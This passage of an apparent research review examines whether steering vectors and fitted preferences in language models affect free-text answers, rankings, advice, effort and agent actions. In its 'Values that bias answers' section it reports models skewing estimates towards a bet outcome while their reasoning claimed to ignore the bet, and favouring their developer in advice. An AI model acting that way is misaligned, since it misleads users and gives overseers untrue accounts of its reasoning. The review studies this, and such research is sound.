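The refusal result might reflect a ceiling. Im and Li found that when Llama 2 already favoured the target answer, positive steering with the averaging method made that answer less likely, by 34 percentage points for refusal. The vector represents the average step from the opposite behaviour to the target, so a model already at the target may overshoot. If the models in Raj's test were already refusing most of the prompts they could be made to refuse, further steering would add few refusals and might reduce them. The preference vector may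 have a similar limit, since positive steering on one of two benign tasks barely changed Gemma's choice.

But sometimes the multiple-choice score is the one with little room to rise. Raj also built separate sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and about language research. On two-option questions from the same field, positive steering with these vectors raised the probability of the sycophantic answer by at most 3 percentage points. Positive steering with the main sycophancy vector raised the free-text score by almost half a point out of 4. Because the vectors differ, this only hints that a weak effect in forced choice does not guarantee a weak effect on advice.

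### Why effects get lost

The failure on hallucination is the most informative, because Raj also tested the same vectors, at the same settings, on unfamiliar two-option questions from a truthfulness benchmark. Steering moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. Since the vectors worked on new questions, the switch to free text more likely caused the failure.

One explanation is that strong steering in any direction disturbs a model enough to make it hallucinate more. At these settings, steering also cut the models' accuracy on grade-school maths problems by about 10 percentage points on average, a drop that did not appear on the three protected benchmarks. Such damage would increase hallucination whichever way the model was steered and hide a real effect of the vector. Steering free text with random directions would test this, but Raj used random directions only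 on two-option questions, where they had almost no effect.

A direction that controls hallucination in free text seems to exist, and the one taken from answer letters may not match it. Hundia and colleagues instructed a model to show a behaviour or its opposite, then removed the instructions and averaged the activations over each complete answer to build a vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Raj tested, this vector raised the hallucination score from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is not exact, because Hundia and colleagues allowed much stronger steering than Raj did and did not limit the loss of other abilities. Their vector may also partly represent an instruction to make things up, which differs from an honest mistake.

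Where the activations are taken from matters even when all the training examples are free text. Hundia and colleagues' best hallucination score on Llama 3.1 was 0.39 when they used only the last token of each answer, and 0.97 when they used the last token before the answer began, with the instructions still in the prompt. The preference vector comes from the end of the user's message, almost the same position as the one that scored 0.97, which is mildly encouraging for its use in free text.

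The main purpose of *Sweep Less, Steer More* was to find a cheaper way to choose the layer. Hundia and colleagues measured how well the activations for a behaviour and its opposite separate along the steering vector at each layer:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. A high d′ means that the groups overlap little. In multiple choice, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. In free text, with vectors averaged over whole answers, the figure was 89%. Trying the top three layers raised these to 97% and 100%.

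A transfer test could use this method to search for a good layer in each format, with high-utility and low-utility tasks as the two groups. But the method could select too late a layer for steering with the preference vector, because the probe predicts Gemma's utilities best several layers after the one where steering works best.

Hundia and colleagues also tried to use an answer's position along the vector to judge whether steering had succeeded. This was almost perfectly accurate for three of five behaviours in multiple choice, but unreliable in free text, where accuracy varied with the behaviour, the model and how they had built the vector. A vector can therefore remain useful for steering in a new format even when an answer's position along it no longer reliably shows whether the steering worked.

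Some vectors are unreliable even in the format they were taken from. Braun examined why steering works on average for some behaviours but fails, or has the opposite effect, on individual questions. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from separate training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations separated well along the vector. Braun infers that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. If a behaviour's activation differences point in dissimilar directions even among multiple-choice questions, their average may have little in common with what the model uses when writing an essay. The preference vector looks promising by this standard, since one direction is enough to reverse nearly all of Gemma's choices between tasks, but those tasks and prompts are fairly uniform.

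### Losses without a change of format

A new topic or task can also weaken steering, so a drop in free text may not come from the change of format. Raj tested sycophancy vectors from two-option political questions on two-option questions about language research, and vice versa. The vectors kept a median of 46.5% of their effect, but results ranged from one case where the effect reversed to others where it more than doubled.

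Effects also differ between kinds of free text. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or screenplay style. They took the vectors from answers to short questions like "What makes a good cup of coffee?", written under instructions to use or avoid the style, and tuned the steering on similar questions. They then had Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B write summaries and emails.

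Second-person narration and a structure with headings transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger. More preferences weakened badly in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest this is because summaries are usually impersonal, so adding a style to them is less natural. Perhaps the tweet style did well because a summary is already short. Part of the change could come from the scoring, because the team used one judge and scale for the short questions and another for the summaries and emails.

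These results make it harder to interpret a low transfer ratio for the preference vector. If steering strongly affects a forced choice between the story and the proof but only weakly affects advice on which supplier to hire, the cause could be the response format or the change of subject, so the tasks should stay the same across formats. It would also help to measure how much of the forced-choice effect remains on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, because the effect on advice is unlikely to be larger than that.

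### Vectors that change what a model recommends

Most of the behaviours above are ways of responding to a user, such as agreeing or refusing. Two other projects steered something closer to a recommendation, but neither took its vectors from forced-choice prompts.

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a chatbot match a user's tastes without a long description of them. For each of five dimensions, including cost (budget or luxury) and ambience (touristy or hipster), they had GPT-4o write replies that would suit users at either end. They trained linear probes on a model's activations to distinguish the two sets of replies, and used the probes' weights as steering directions. In five models with up to 9 billion parameters, steering shifted replies to 30 open questions about travel, shopping, restaurants and recipes. Within a moderate range, the shift grew almost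 in proportion to the steering strength.

In one example, the user asked for camping supplies on a budget. The model suggested a spacious dome tent with a mesh canopy for stargazing when steered towards luxury, and buying a used tent or borrowing one from friends when steered towards budget. The advice itself changed here, but the main measure was how much more a reply resembled Yelp reviews of expensive places than reviews of cheap ones. A model could raise that score by describing the same tent in grander words. In a study with 14 users, Bo and colleagues also found that the steered chatbots matched users' stated preferences better than an unsteered one did. That study was small, but its result does not depend on the similarity measure.

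Choices in code are easier to score, because a program is either in Python or in C++. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, studied five such pairs of languages or libraries. For each pair, they averaged a model's activations over the prompts that called for each option, then subtracted one average from the other. They then added the difference to the model's activations at every token of prompts that mentioned neither option.

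Without steering, the three models usually chose the more popular tools. Steering shifted their choices substantially, and in CodeGemma-7B it often determined them almost completely. It worked less well for rarer libraries and for Llama 3.1 8B, and very strong steering made the code repetitive or incomplete. In many cases, the steered model used the target language or library even when the prompt explicitly requested the other one. The neutral prompts did not list the options, so this is good causal evidence that steering along a single direction can determine a choice in free-form output.

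However, each of these vectors favours a particular kind of option. A C++ vector favours C++ in any prompt, much as the instruction "use C++" would, and a luxury vector favours expensive things. Neither has to reflect how much the model values C++ or luxury. A utility direction has no such target and should favour whichever task's description researchers add it to. It can affect advice only if the model compares the two descriptions and uses the comparison in its reply, whereas a vector for writing fiction could make the model recommend the story without comparing them.

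A transfer test could still use a fiction vector to check whether the model's recommendations can be shifted at all, which is also the purpose of telling the model that it loves fiction.

### A direction for agreement that works in several formats

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) describe the closest parallel to the preference vector, a direction they found in eight models. They showed each model statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", had it answer A for support or B for oppose, and took the direction along which the activations just before the answer varied most. In the main model, Qwen2.5-14B, a statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer.

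The direction could partly encode the letter A, which always meant support in these prompts, but that would not explain all of its effects. Steering along it also shifted the model's ratings of its support on a scale from 0 to 9, and its judgements of whether news headlines were positive or negative, for which the answer options used different letters. Lu and colleagues had also chosen a layer where a similar direction appeared when the model gave the 0 to 9 ratings.

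Lu and colleagues argue that the direction combines "good" with "true". The positions of true and false statements along it correlated almost perfectly with their positions along a direction fitted to simple facts, although the two directions were only moderately similar (0.64). The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may be related to Lu and colleagues' direction.

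Steering also changed the reasoning that a model wrote before answering. When the model was steered towards the wrong answer about whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". These prompts still ended in a choice between right and wrong, so Lu and colleagues added an open task. The model critically evaluated a debatable claim, such as "Aliens have visited Earth", and finished with a one-sentence conclusion in its own words. As the steering strength rose, both the reasoning and the conclusion moved steadily from opposing the claim to supporting it, and the conclusion changed more. The pattern held across models.

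This is strong evidence that a direction taken from A-or-B prompts can change the position a model argues for in free text. The arguments got worse at the extremes, and the judge rated only 37% of them as sound at the strongest push towards support. But the position had already shifted at lower strengths, so general disruption can't explain the whole effect.

However, endorsing a claim is different from choosing between options. Lu and colleagues steered every token, which should make the model more likely to agree with whatever claim the prompt contains. The steered model would probably agree if the user with the free evening wrote, "I think I should check the proof", but it would have no claim to agree with if the user only described the story and the proof. Similarly, in another of their experiments, where the model had to choose between two words, steering shifted its choice in pairs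 like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on neutral pairs like "apple" and "banana". Adding the direction only to the description of one task would test whether it can also make the model favour that task over another that it would otherwise choose about equally often.

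## Whether fitted preferences predict advice, rankings and effort

No steering experiment has yet shown whether a utility direction changes which option a model recommends, but the model's ordinary outputs suggest where to expect an effect. If its forced-choice utilities fail to predict some kind of behaviour, a direction that encodes those utilities probably doesn't drive that behaviour. Steering might still change the behaviour, though, because it can push activations further than any real option does.

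If the utilities predict a behaviour, a single value signal could be causing both the forced choices and the behaviour, but so could a shared belief. A model that believes malaria nets do more good than opera houses will pick the nets in a forced choice and also recommend them to a donor.

### Open-ended choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models choose what they value most when they answer in free text instead of with a letter. In one question, the model had to say which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire. The researchers measured how often the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. This rate rose with model capability and passed 60% in the largest models.

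The 60% figure is hard to interpret because Mazeika and colleagues give no chance level. If the model had ten paintings to choose from, chance would be 10% and the utilities would predict its answers well, but with only two paintings, 60% would be barely better than chance. The paper also gives the number of questions only as N. Fame could explain many of the matches too, because a model is most likely to think of a museum's best-known painting and probably also ranks it highest.

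These questions are more open than a choice between A and B, but unlike most requests for advice, they still demand a single winner.

A second result comes closer to a causal test. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on forced choices to match its preferences to those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open-ended answers before fine-tuning, and in 30.0% afterwards, when measured against its new utilities. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities in open-ended answers.

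If true, that would be important, because training on forced choices would also have changed free-form ones. But the model already agreed with the assembly on almost three-quarters of pairs, so its favourite option may have stayed the same for most questions. In that case, a model whose free-form answers had not changed would also show only a small drop. It would be more informative to measure how often the model named its new favourite on questions where the favourite had changed. This kind of transfer has also failed before, when fine-tuning Llama 2 to pick the letters of sycophantic answers did not make its free text more sycophantic.

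Wang and colleagues tested the reverse, using free-form behaviour to predict forced choices. They let models write about anything, then had a language model compose questions that would elicit similar texts. When twenty models chose between these questions and real ones from Quora, nearly all preferred the questions based on free writing to every other category, often by a wide margin.

This suggests that what models write about when given no options partly matches what they pick from a pair. However, the favoured questions were also the only machine-written ones in that comparison. Wang and colleagues found separately that models prefer well-written questions, so style may account for part of the result.

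### Rankings and donation advice

Slama and colleagues tested advice more systematically, with five frontier models and 72 entities a user might donate to. They asked about every pair five times, varying the order, and turned each entity's wins into a preference score. They compared these scores with the models' answers to other prompts.

| What the model had to do | Entities | Rank correlation with pairwise preferences, across the five models |
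|---|---|---|
| Rank the entities in one list | 36 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Tell a user which of two entities to donate to | 72 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide $100,000 among the entities for a user | 36 | 0.80 to 0.91 |

The fitted preferences predict rankings and advice very well. Models could also alphabetize the same 36 entities almost perfectly, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so a general habit of sorting names doesn't explain the agreement.

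But the questions were nearly the same each time. In the preference prompt, the model had to choose which entity had the most positive impact on the world, and in the donation prompt, which one the user should donate to. Impact is an obvious reason to donate, so a model with stable beliefs about impact would give matching answers even if it had no preferences of its own. The $100,000 prompt even included an instruction to give more to "more useful" entities. So these results show that the models rate impact consistently across formats, but they are weak evidence that liking an entity affects advice.

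The advice was also far from free-form, since the donation prompts listed the candidates and, for pairs, required only a name. To reduce refusals, Slama and colleagues either instructed the model to begin with a set phrase or wrote the phrase into its reply. They caution that answers in such restricted formats may not carry over to open conversation. Mahajan and colleagues had earlier given another reason for caution when they found that agreement between two measures of a model's values can collapse once the model may answer "depends".

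The list ranking is useful because it changes the format while keeping the question almost the same. A correlation above 0.9 means that a model compares options in much the same way whether it sees two or thirty-six. If the preference vector contributes to that comparison, using it to steer one item should also change that item's position in a ranked list.

Refusals are the only behaviour in this part of the study that the prompts did not ask for. Without the set phrase, the models often declined to give donation advice, so Slama and colleagues repeated each query up to 100 times and counted the attempts. The models refused more often when the pair included entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Pairing two low-ranked entities increased refusals by more than the sum of their separate effects.

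In three of the five models, the stated reasons for refusing also varied with preference. For the most preferred quarter of entities, 96–99% of refusals described the donation as a personal decision. For the least preferred quarter, 51–61% did, and 27–30% appealed to neutrality instead.

This pattern could arise because the model is more willing to help causes it likes, but it could also arise because models may have learned to avoid controversial topics. A controversial organisation would probably also score low on positive impact. The appeals to neutrality fit the controversy explanation well. Models also seem generally reluctant to give this sort of help, since all twenty models that Wang and colleagues tested ranked requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements well below other questions.

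### Accuracy when a preferred cause would benefit

The same preferences were much less predictive when the model could help an entity only by doing a task well. In one test, a user in a competition promised to donate $1,000 in winnings to a named entity. The model had to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage from BoolQ, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

On the main set of 9,427 questions, accuracy rose with preference in two models (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64) and showed no relationship with it in two others. In the fifth, accuracy fell slightly as preference rose (−0.24), and this decline was statistically significant only on a second set of questions. The effects were small despite these correlations. In the model with the 0.64 correlation, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred entities and 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues report that every difference in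 favour of preferred entities was below one percentage point.

A yes-or-no question about a short passage leaves little room for extra effort, especially as the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Slama and colleagues therefore also tested agentic tasks, which leave more room. They gave the models a command line, Python and web search for 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of security challenges. The user again promised a donation, this time to one of the five entities the model liked most or one of the five it liked least. Preference for the recipient had no significant effect on success in any model.

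This null result rules out only large effects. Each model made 2,650 attempts at GAIA tasks and 800 at Cybench tasks. If the attempts were independent and half succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between liked and disliked entities would be about ±4 percentage points on GAIA and ±7 on Cybench. The study therefore could not reliably detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. Slama and colleagues also found no significant difference between the effects on agentic tasks and on BoolQ, so the study is not evidence that preferences affect agentic tasks less than question answering.

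These tasks measure whether the agent succeeds, not what it chooses to do, so they provide little evidence about whether a utility direction would make an agent work on the story instead of the proof.

### Quality of writing for a preferred reward

Zhou and Ackerman looked for effort in writing, where it is easier to see. They fitted separate utilities for each of seven models, over outcomes such as the number of people saved in a given country, the number of animals saved, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held out from fitting.

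The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In each matched pair of prompts, one offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the reward. The researchers ran other comparisons the same way to check that quality could change at all.

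| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first text won, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility reward | Low-utility reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Added instruction to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful reward | No reward | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

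The top of the interval for a preferred reward is only 3.6 points above chance, whereas the effort instruction adds almost 27. A larger utility gap between the two rewards did not reliably increase the effect. The models had room to improve, because the effort instruction easily beat the same ordinary prompt that the preferred reward did not improve on. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

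This is good evidence that fitted utilities over outcomes do not work as incentives for better writing. It is weaker evidence about utilities over tasks, which Gilg and colleagues used to fit the preference vector. A model could put more effort into a story because it likes writing stories, even if it doesn't care whether the story wins money for pandas.

The harmful rewards, such as funding for bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, did lower the quality of the texts, so a consequence mentioned in the prompt can change quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose rewards that training had probably taught models to reject, and removed outright refusals before comparing the texts. The lower quality could therefore be a milder form of refusal.

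The ordinary rewards show traces of the same thing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that preferred rewards seemed to win more often when the gap in utility was largest, but only because models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low. Models wrote no better for preferred policies than they did when the prompt offered no reward. This resembles the asymmetry in steering Gemma's choices between benign tasks, but the two experiments differ too much for the resemblance to be much evidence.

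### Objections to the null result

In the forum discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, one commenter suggested that models can probably tell that the competition is fake. Ackerman replied that harmful rewards in the same prompts did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. The first point is not decisive, because a model might react to any mention of bioweapons even if it did not believe that anyone would fund them. The second point is stronger, but only for models that reveal their suspicions in their reasoning.

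Another commenter proposed a more natural incentive, in which the user is a student who needs to pass a class to begin a career saving giant pandas. The commenter acknowledged that the model would then be weighing one person's career instead of the lives of pandas. Ackerman added that realistic prompts can easily hint at what the researcher wants, and that models pick up such hints.

A third asked how people would behave in the same experiment. Ackerman agreed that human data would be useful but thought the conclusion stood without it. The objection seems more serious than Ackerman allowed. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* contrasts models with humans, whose values motivate them to act, but it's far from obvious that a person would write a noticeably better 300-word essay about bike lanes to save pandas than to save cockroaches. If people also showed no difference, the experiment couldn't distinguish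 wanting something from merely ranking it higher.

The last objection was that other researchers had already found preferences that drive behaviour. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the alternative. The ratings also correlated with a judge model's scores for overall performance (0.33 to 0.41) and for effort and engagement (0.31 to 0.44).

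Ackerman replied that these correlations compare different tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the reward. A model's stated motivation may partly be a forecast of how well it will do. For example, counting from one to a billion gets a low motivation rating, and it would get a poor score for completion whatever the model wanted. Nahum and colleagues' own analysis supports this reading. When they had models break down their motivation, the overall rating followed interest, challenge and value, and also a second factor made up of mastery and fear.

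Nahum and colleagues also ran experiments that avoid this problem by adding a sentence to a task without changing the task itself. Promising a $1,000 reward made models much more likely to choose the task, but sentences meant to motivate them did not consistently improve their work. Calling the task meaningless lowered performance and effort in every model. As with the harmful rewards, it was easier to make the work worse than better. However, some of the discouraging sentences came close to instructing the model not to try, such as a statement that there was no point in trying hard.

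### Values that bias answers

The weak effects on effort contrast with *Value Leakage*, in which Betley and colleagues found that models' values often change their answers even when the user wants an unbiased one. In the clearest example, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of something hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Betley and colleagues set the threshold at the model's usual median estimate, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on each side half the time.

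Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the side of the threshold that led to the good outcome about 90% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.6. Claude models often revised their assumptions until the estimate crossed the threshold, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. The bias also appeared when the stakes weren't moral, and it was among the strongest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend might have to run 200 metres naked.

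In another test, Betley and colleagues gave models two leisure activities for a weekend in Los Angeles and told them to choose one at random. They had separately asked the models to rate 100 such activities. In GPT-5.5, an activity's rating correlated at 0.82 with how often the model chose it. Giving the model a clock as a source of randomness lowered the correlation to 0.53, and giving it a coin-flipping tool lowered it to 0.14. The clock helped less because the model often saw the time before deciding which activity an odd or even time would select. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

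The prompts in this test still list two numbered options, so the test is a forced choice with an instruction to ignore preferences. It shows that preferences can influence a selection despite that instruction. But the models' ratings of each activity's benefit to the user were very similar to their preference ratings, so some models may have been trying to choose what was best for the group.

The best example of free-form advice involves a user who is deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one and asks only for relevant research papers, each with a two-sentence summary. When Anthropic was making the offer, 50% of Claude Fable 5's responses cited a paper on how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of that paper were also more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. All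 the Claude models in this test were biased towards Anthropic, the OpenAI models showed no bias towards their own company, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

The prompt here listed no permitted answers, and the user hadn't asked the model to judge the job. A circuit that only maps listed options to a letter could not produce this bias. However, Betley and colleagues inferred the preference for Anthropic from the advice itself, not from fitted utilities. The result shows that something like a value can shape free-form advice, but not that forced-choice utilities measure it.

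Another experiment had coding agents pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. The same model had written all four, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic and two OpenAI models. An unbiased agent would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematics questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 chose answers labelled as Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and answers labelled as GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex agent showed no preference between those two labels on mathematics questions but favoured GPT-4o on general questions.

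Both agents also preferred labels of more capable models, but this could reflect a shortcut to finding the best answer rather than a value. An instruction to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude's agent but not in Codex. Naming the permitted columns removed it in both.

Finally, Betley and colleagues measured persistence by counting how many times an agent tried to send a small amount of bitcoin to a recipient before giving up. The payment tool always failed. The number of attempts correlated with the model's stated preference for a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

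This looks like the effort that Zhou and Ackerman failed to find, but it's less certain than the other results. Betley and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. It covered only about fifteen recipients, so the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.50 runs from roughly zero to 0.8. The agents may also have been cautious about sending money to political organisations. That would lower their persistence without showing that they tried harder for recipients they liked.

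### Selecting an option and working harder for it

Most of these results make sense if preferences affect which answer or action a model selects but have little effect on how well it carries out a task. The model could secure the donation in the giraffe test by choosing a different number, but in the essay competition it had to write a better essay. In Nahum and colleagues' study, the same promise of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task but did not reliably make them better at it.

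The money transfer fits this pattern better than it first seems to, because the agent had to decide after each failed payment whether to try again or stop. Its persistence was therefore a series of small choices. A model writing an essay has no comparable point at which it chooses between higher and lower quality.

Training may explain the difference. Developers reward models for doing good work on almost every task, whoever benefits, which would leave little room for a preference to add effort. Training gives much weaker guidance on which of two reasonable activities to suggest or which of several defensible estimates to report, so a small preference can decide the outcome. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences on tasks. They also suggest that the preferences may simply be shallow associations, strong enough to order a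 list but too weak to change much else.

The two explanations imply different effects of steering. If training for helpfulness suppresses the model's preferences, strong steering along a utility direction might overcome that suppression and change the quality of the model's work. If the preferences are shallow, steering should change little beyond choices and rankings.

The distinction has exceptions. Two models in the BoolQ test were slightly more accurate for causes they preferred, and harmful rewards made writing worse. The distinction also rests on comparisons between studies that measured preferences differently. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to pairwise choices, whereas Betley and colleagues used ratings or inferred values from behaviour. A single experiment could avoid this problem by fitting utilities to one set of outcomes, then attaching those outcomes to an estimate the model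 can adjust and to an essay it has to write well.

Given the behavioural evidence, the preference vector is more likely to affect rankings and advice than effort. Researchers could test the vector by applying it to the words that describe a reward and measuring the quality of the resulting essay. Since natural differences in utility don't change essay quality, a large improvement would suggest that the vector adds general eagerness, or that the steering is too strong to reflect the model's normal behaviour.

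### The missing steering experiment

A search found no studies that steer a fitted utility direction and then score a model's recommendations or ranked lists. The closest were the two-task experiments by Gilg and colleagues and the programming-language experiments by Rahman and colleagues.

Researchers have begun to compare preferences across formats without steering. For example, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) puts preferences from choice tasks and games on one scale. Slama and colleagues suggest using steering vectors to test whether preferences cause the behaviour they predict.

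The $100,000 prompt would need only small changes for this purpose. Researchers could give Gemma a short list of charities with a description of each, steer one description at layer 23, and record how much money the model assigns to that charity. They would have to remove the instruction to favour more useful causes, so that the model had to choose its own basis for dividing the money. The amounts would also show shifts too small to change which charity ranks first. Because the prompt would supply the list of charities, the experiment would test ranking and allocation rather than open advice.

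## Multi-step and tool-using decisions

An agent usually takes several steps to choose between two tasks. If the story and the proof are in separate files and it has time for only one, it lists the folder, opens a file, writes notes, perhaps opens the other file, and starts work. A preference could affect any of these steps.

### Where a utility direction could enter

The agent comes up with some of its options while planning. It might consider asking the user for guidance or outlining both tasks, although neither idea is in the folder. A utility direction could influence which ideas the agent writes down, but researchers cannot steer the tokens that describe an idea until the agent has generated them. Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" to do whatever they liked with a command line and web tools. This setting would suit a test of how a utility direction affects planning, but they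 observed the models without steering them.

Other options appear in tool results, where researchers could steer the description of a task much as they steered a passage in a business document. But the agent reads the files one at a time, so if it opens the story task first and starts writing, it never compares the two tasks. Its choice then depends more on the order of the files than on the tasks' utilities.

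Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. A value signal could make that text favor the story, and the text would then keep influencing later steps after the steering had stopped, as the steered passages did in Berg and Kaiser's experiment with zones. Reasoning can also cancel the signal's effect. If the agent notes that the proof is due tomorrow, it can follow that note at every later step without evaluating the tasks again.

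An agent's instructions leave less room for preference than a forced-choice prompt does. Gemma could usually pick either of two harmless tasks without doing anything wrong, but an agent usually has a goal set by someone else, and many actions are plainly better or worse for reaching it. Preference is most likely to determine the choice when several actions serve the goal about equally well. This could be one reason Slama and colleagues found no effect on agentic benchmarks when success would benefit a cause the model liked.

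Planning can also weaken a push, because the thing the agent values may lie several steps away. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, the value of an action a in a situation s is

Q(s, a) = E[ΔU + δV(s′)]

where ΔU is the immediate change in utility, V(s′) is the value of the best way to continue from the next situation, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the future. Suppose the agent gets the value of a finished story only five steps after opening the file. Steering that adds 1.0 to the utility of the finished story then adds δ⁵ to the value of opening the file, which is 0.33 if δ is 0.8. A general decision variable could therefore have a weak effect on an agent's first action even if it worked exactly as it does in forced choice.

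Steering applied as the agent names a tool may come too late to involve any evaluation of the options. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steering at the last layer changes only the scores for the first output token, so it can't switch the model between two tools whose names begin with the same token. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, steering made models call tools more often, but they still mostly chose tools that suited the task.

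After each action the agent can continue, retry or switch, so a small effect of steering can accumulate over many steps. Suppose an agent working on the proof has a 5% chance at each step of abandoning it for the story. Over ten steps, it abandons the proof 40% of the time. If steering adds 0.25 units to the story's utility at every step, the chance per step rises to about 8% and the chance over ten steps to 57%. The increase from 40% to 57% corresponds to about 0.43 units on the utility scale, so a transfer ratio calculated from the final outcome would be almost twice the ratio for a single step.

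Later steps can also undo the effect of steering. If steering makes the agent open the story first, the agent may still read the proof before it starts work, and then the early change makes no difference.

### Value signals that agents do not act on

Luo and colleagues steered an agent in a way that closely resembles the forced-choice experiments on Gemma. Part of their study used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches, clicks on products and earns a reward for buying something that matches the user's request. They estimated how good each click was by letting the model continue from that point 40 times and averaging the rewards. They then trained a linear probe on the tokens that named two products to predict which product would lead to the higher reward.

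In 40–44% of the comparisons, the agent favoured the worse product although the probe identified the better one. Luo and colleagues tried to make the agent's choices match the probe by pushing the tokens of the two products opposite ways along the probe's direction, much as Gilg and colleagues did with two task descriptions. A push of the size the probe implied had little effect. A larger push worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

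Another edit worked better. A probe looks for the direction that best predicts value, and it may rely on a part of the activations that the model itself doesn't use. Luo and colleagues instead fitted how the activations change when the value changes, by choosing B to minimise

Σ w_i‖Δh_i − BΔv_i‖² + λ‖B‖²

where Δh is the difference in activations between two actions, Δv is the difference in their values, w weights each comparison and λ penalises large entries in B. In WebShop, B is a single direction. Steering with it raised the average reward in all three models tested, most clearly in Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.358 to 0.452. In a small maze, the same method raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 14% to 30%. When the researchers shuffled the values before fitting B, or used a random direction of the same size, they didn't get the same pattern of effects.

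The preference vector is also a probe's direction. It clearly affects Gemma's forced choices, but it might not affect Gemma's actions in a shopping task. A null result there would not show that preferences have no influence on the agent, because a direction fitted the other way might still affect its actions. The parallel is only partial, because value in WebShop means expected reward.

The results also show that steering can change many of an agent's actions with little effect on its reward. Steering changed 55% of Qwen2.5-32B's decisions at the steered steps, but the reward rose by less than 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B, it changed 42% of decisions and raised the reward only from 0.473 to 0.501. Some of the changes were probably mistakes, because the probe ordered only about 80% of product pairs correctly. Others may have made little difference because the agent could go back and click on something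 else. Recording only what the agent bought would therefore miss much of the effect of steering.

### Allocation games and job search

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared steering in a one-shot game with steering in a job search. The game was a version of the dictator game in which a player offers someone else a share p of a pot of money. The player keeps the whole pot if the other person refuses, so a purely selfish player offers nothing.

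Most models offered close to half, at least in some wordings, while Gemma 3 offered nothing. Cook and colleagues fitted a utility function to the offers:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

Here α measures dislike of keeping more than half, and β measures dislike of giving away more than half. A player prefers an equal split to keeping everything when α is above 0.5. The estimates of α, converted from the paper's logarithms, are about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of nine models, compared with about 0.42 for people in a meta-analysis. Gemma 3's offers never varied, so its α could not be estimated. The size of the pot hardly mattered, so these preferences look fairly stable.

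Cook and colleagues derived the control vectors from pairs of prompts that disguised the game as a currency trade, not from the fitted utilities. One prompt in each pair told the model to be "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "a fair and equitable agent", or similar words. The researchers computed the vector from the difference in activations between the two and added it to the model's activations as it ran.

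The vector also shifted offers in the ordinary dictator game. Pushing towards self-interest moved them towards zero, and pushing the other way moved them towards an equal split. Cook and colleagues call these shifts considerable but give no average effect, though they plot the distribution of about 100 answers at each strength. Gemma 3 moved towards equal offers only at extreme strengths. The prompts in each pair differed in an instruction, so the vector may partly represent being told to be fair rather than valuing fairness.

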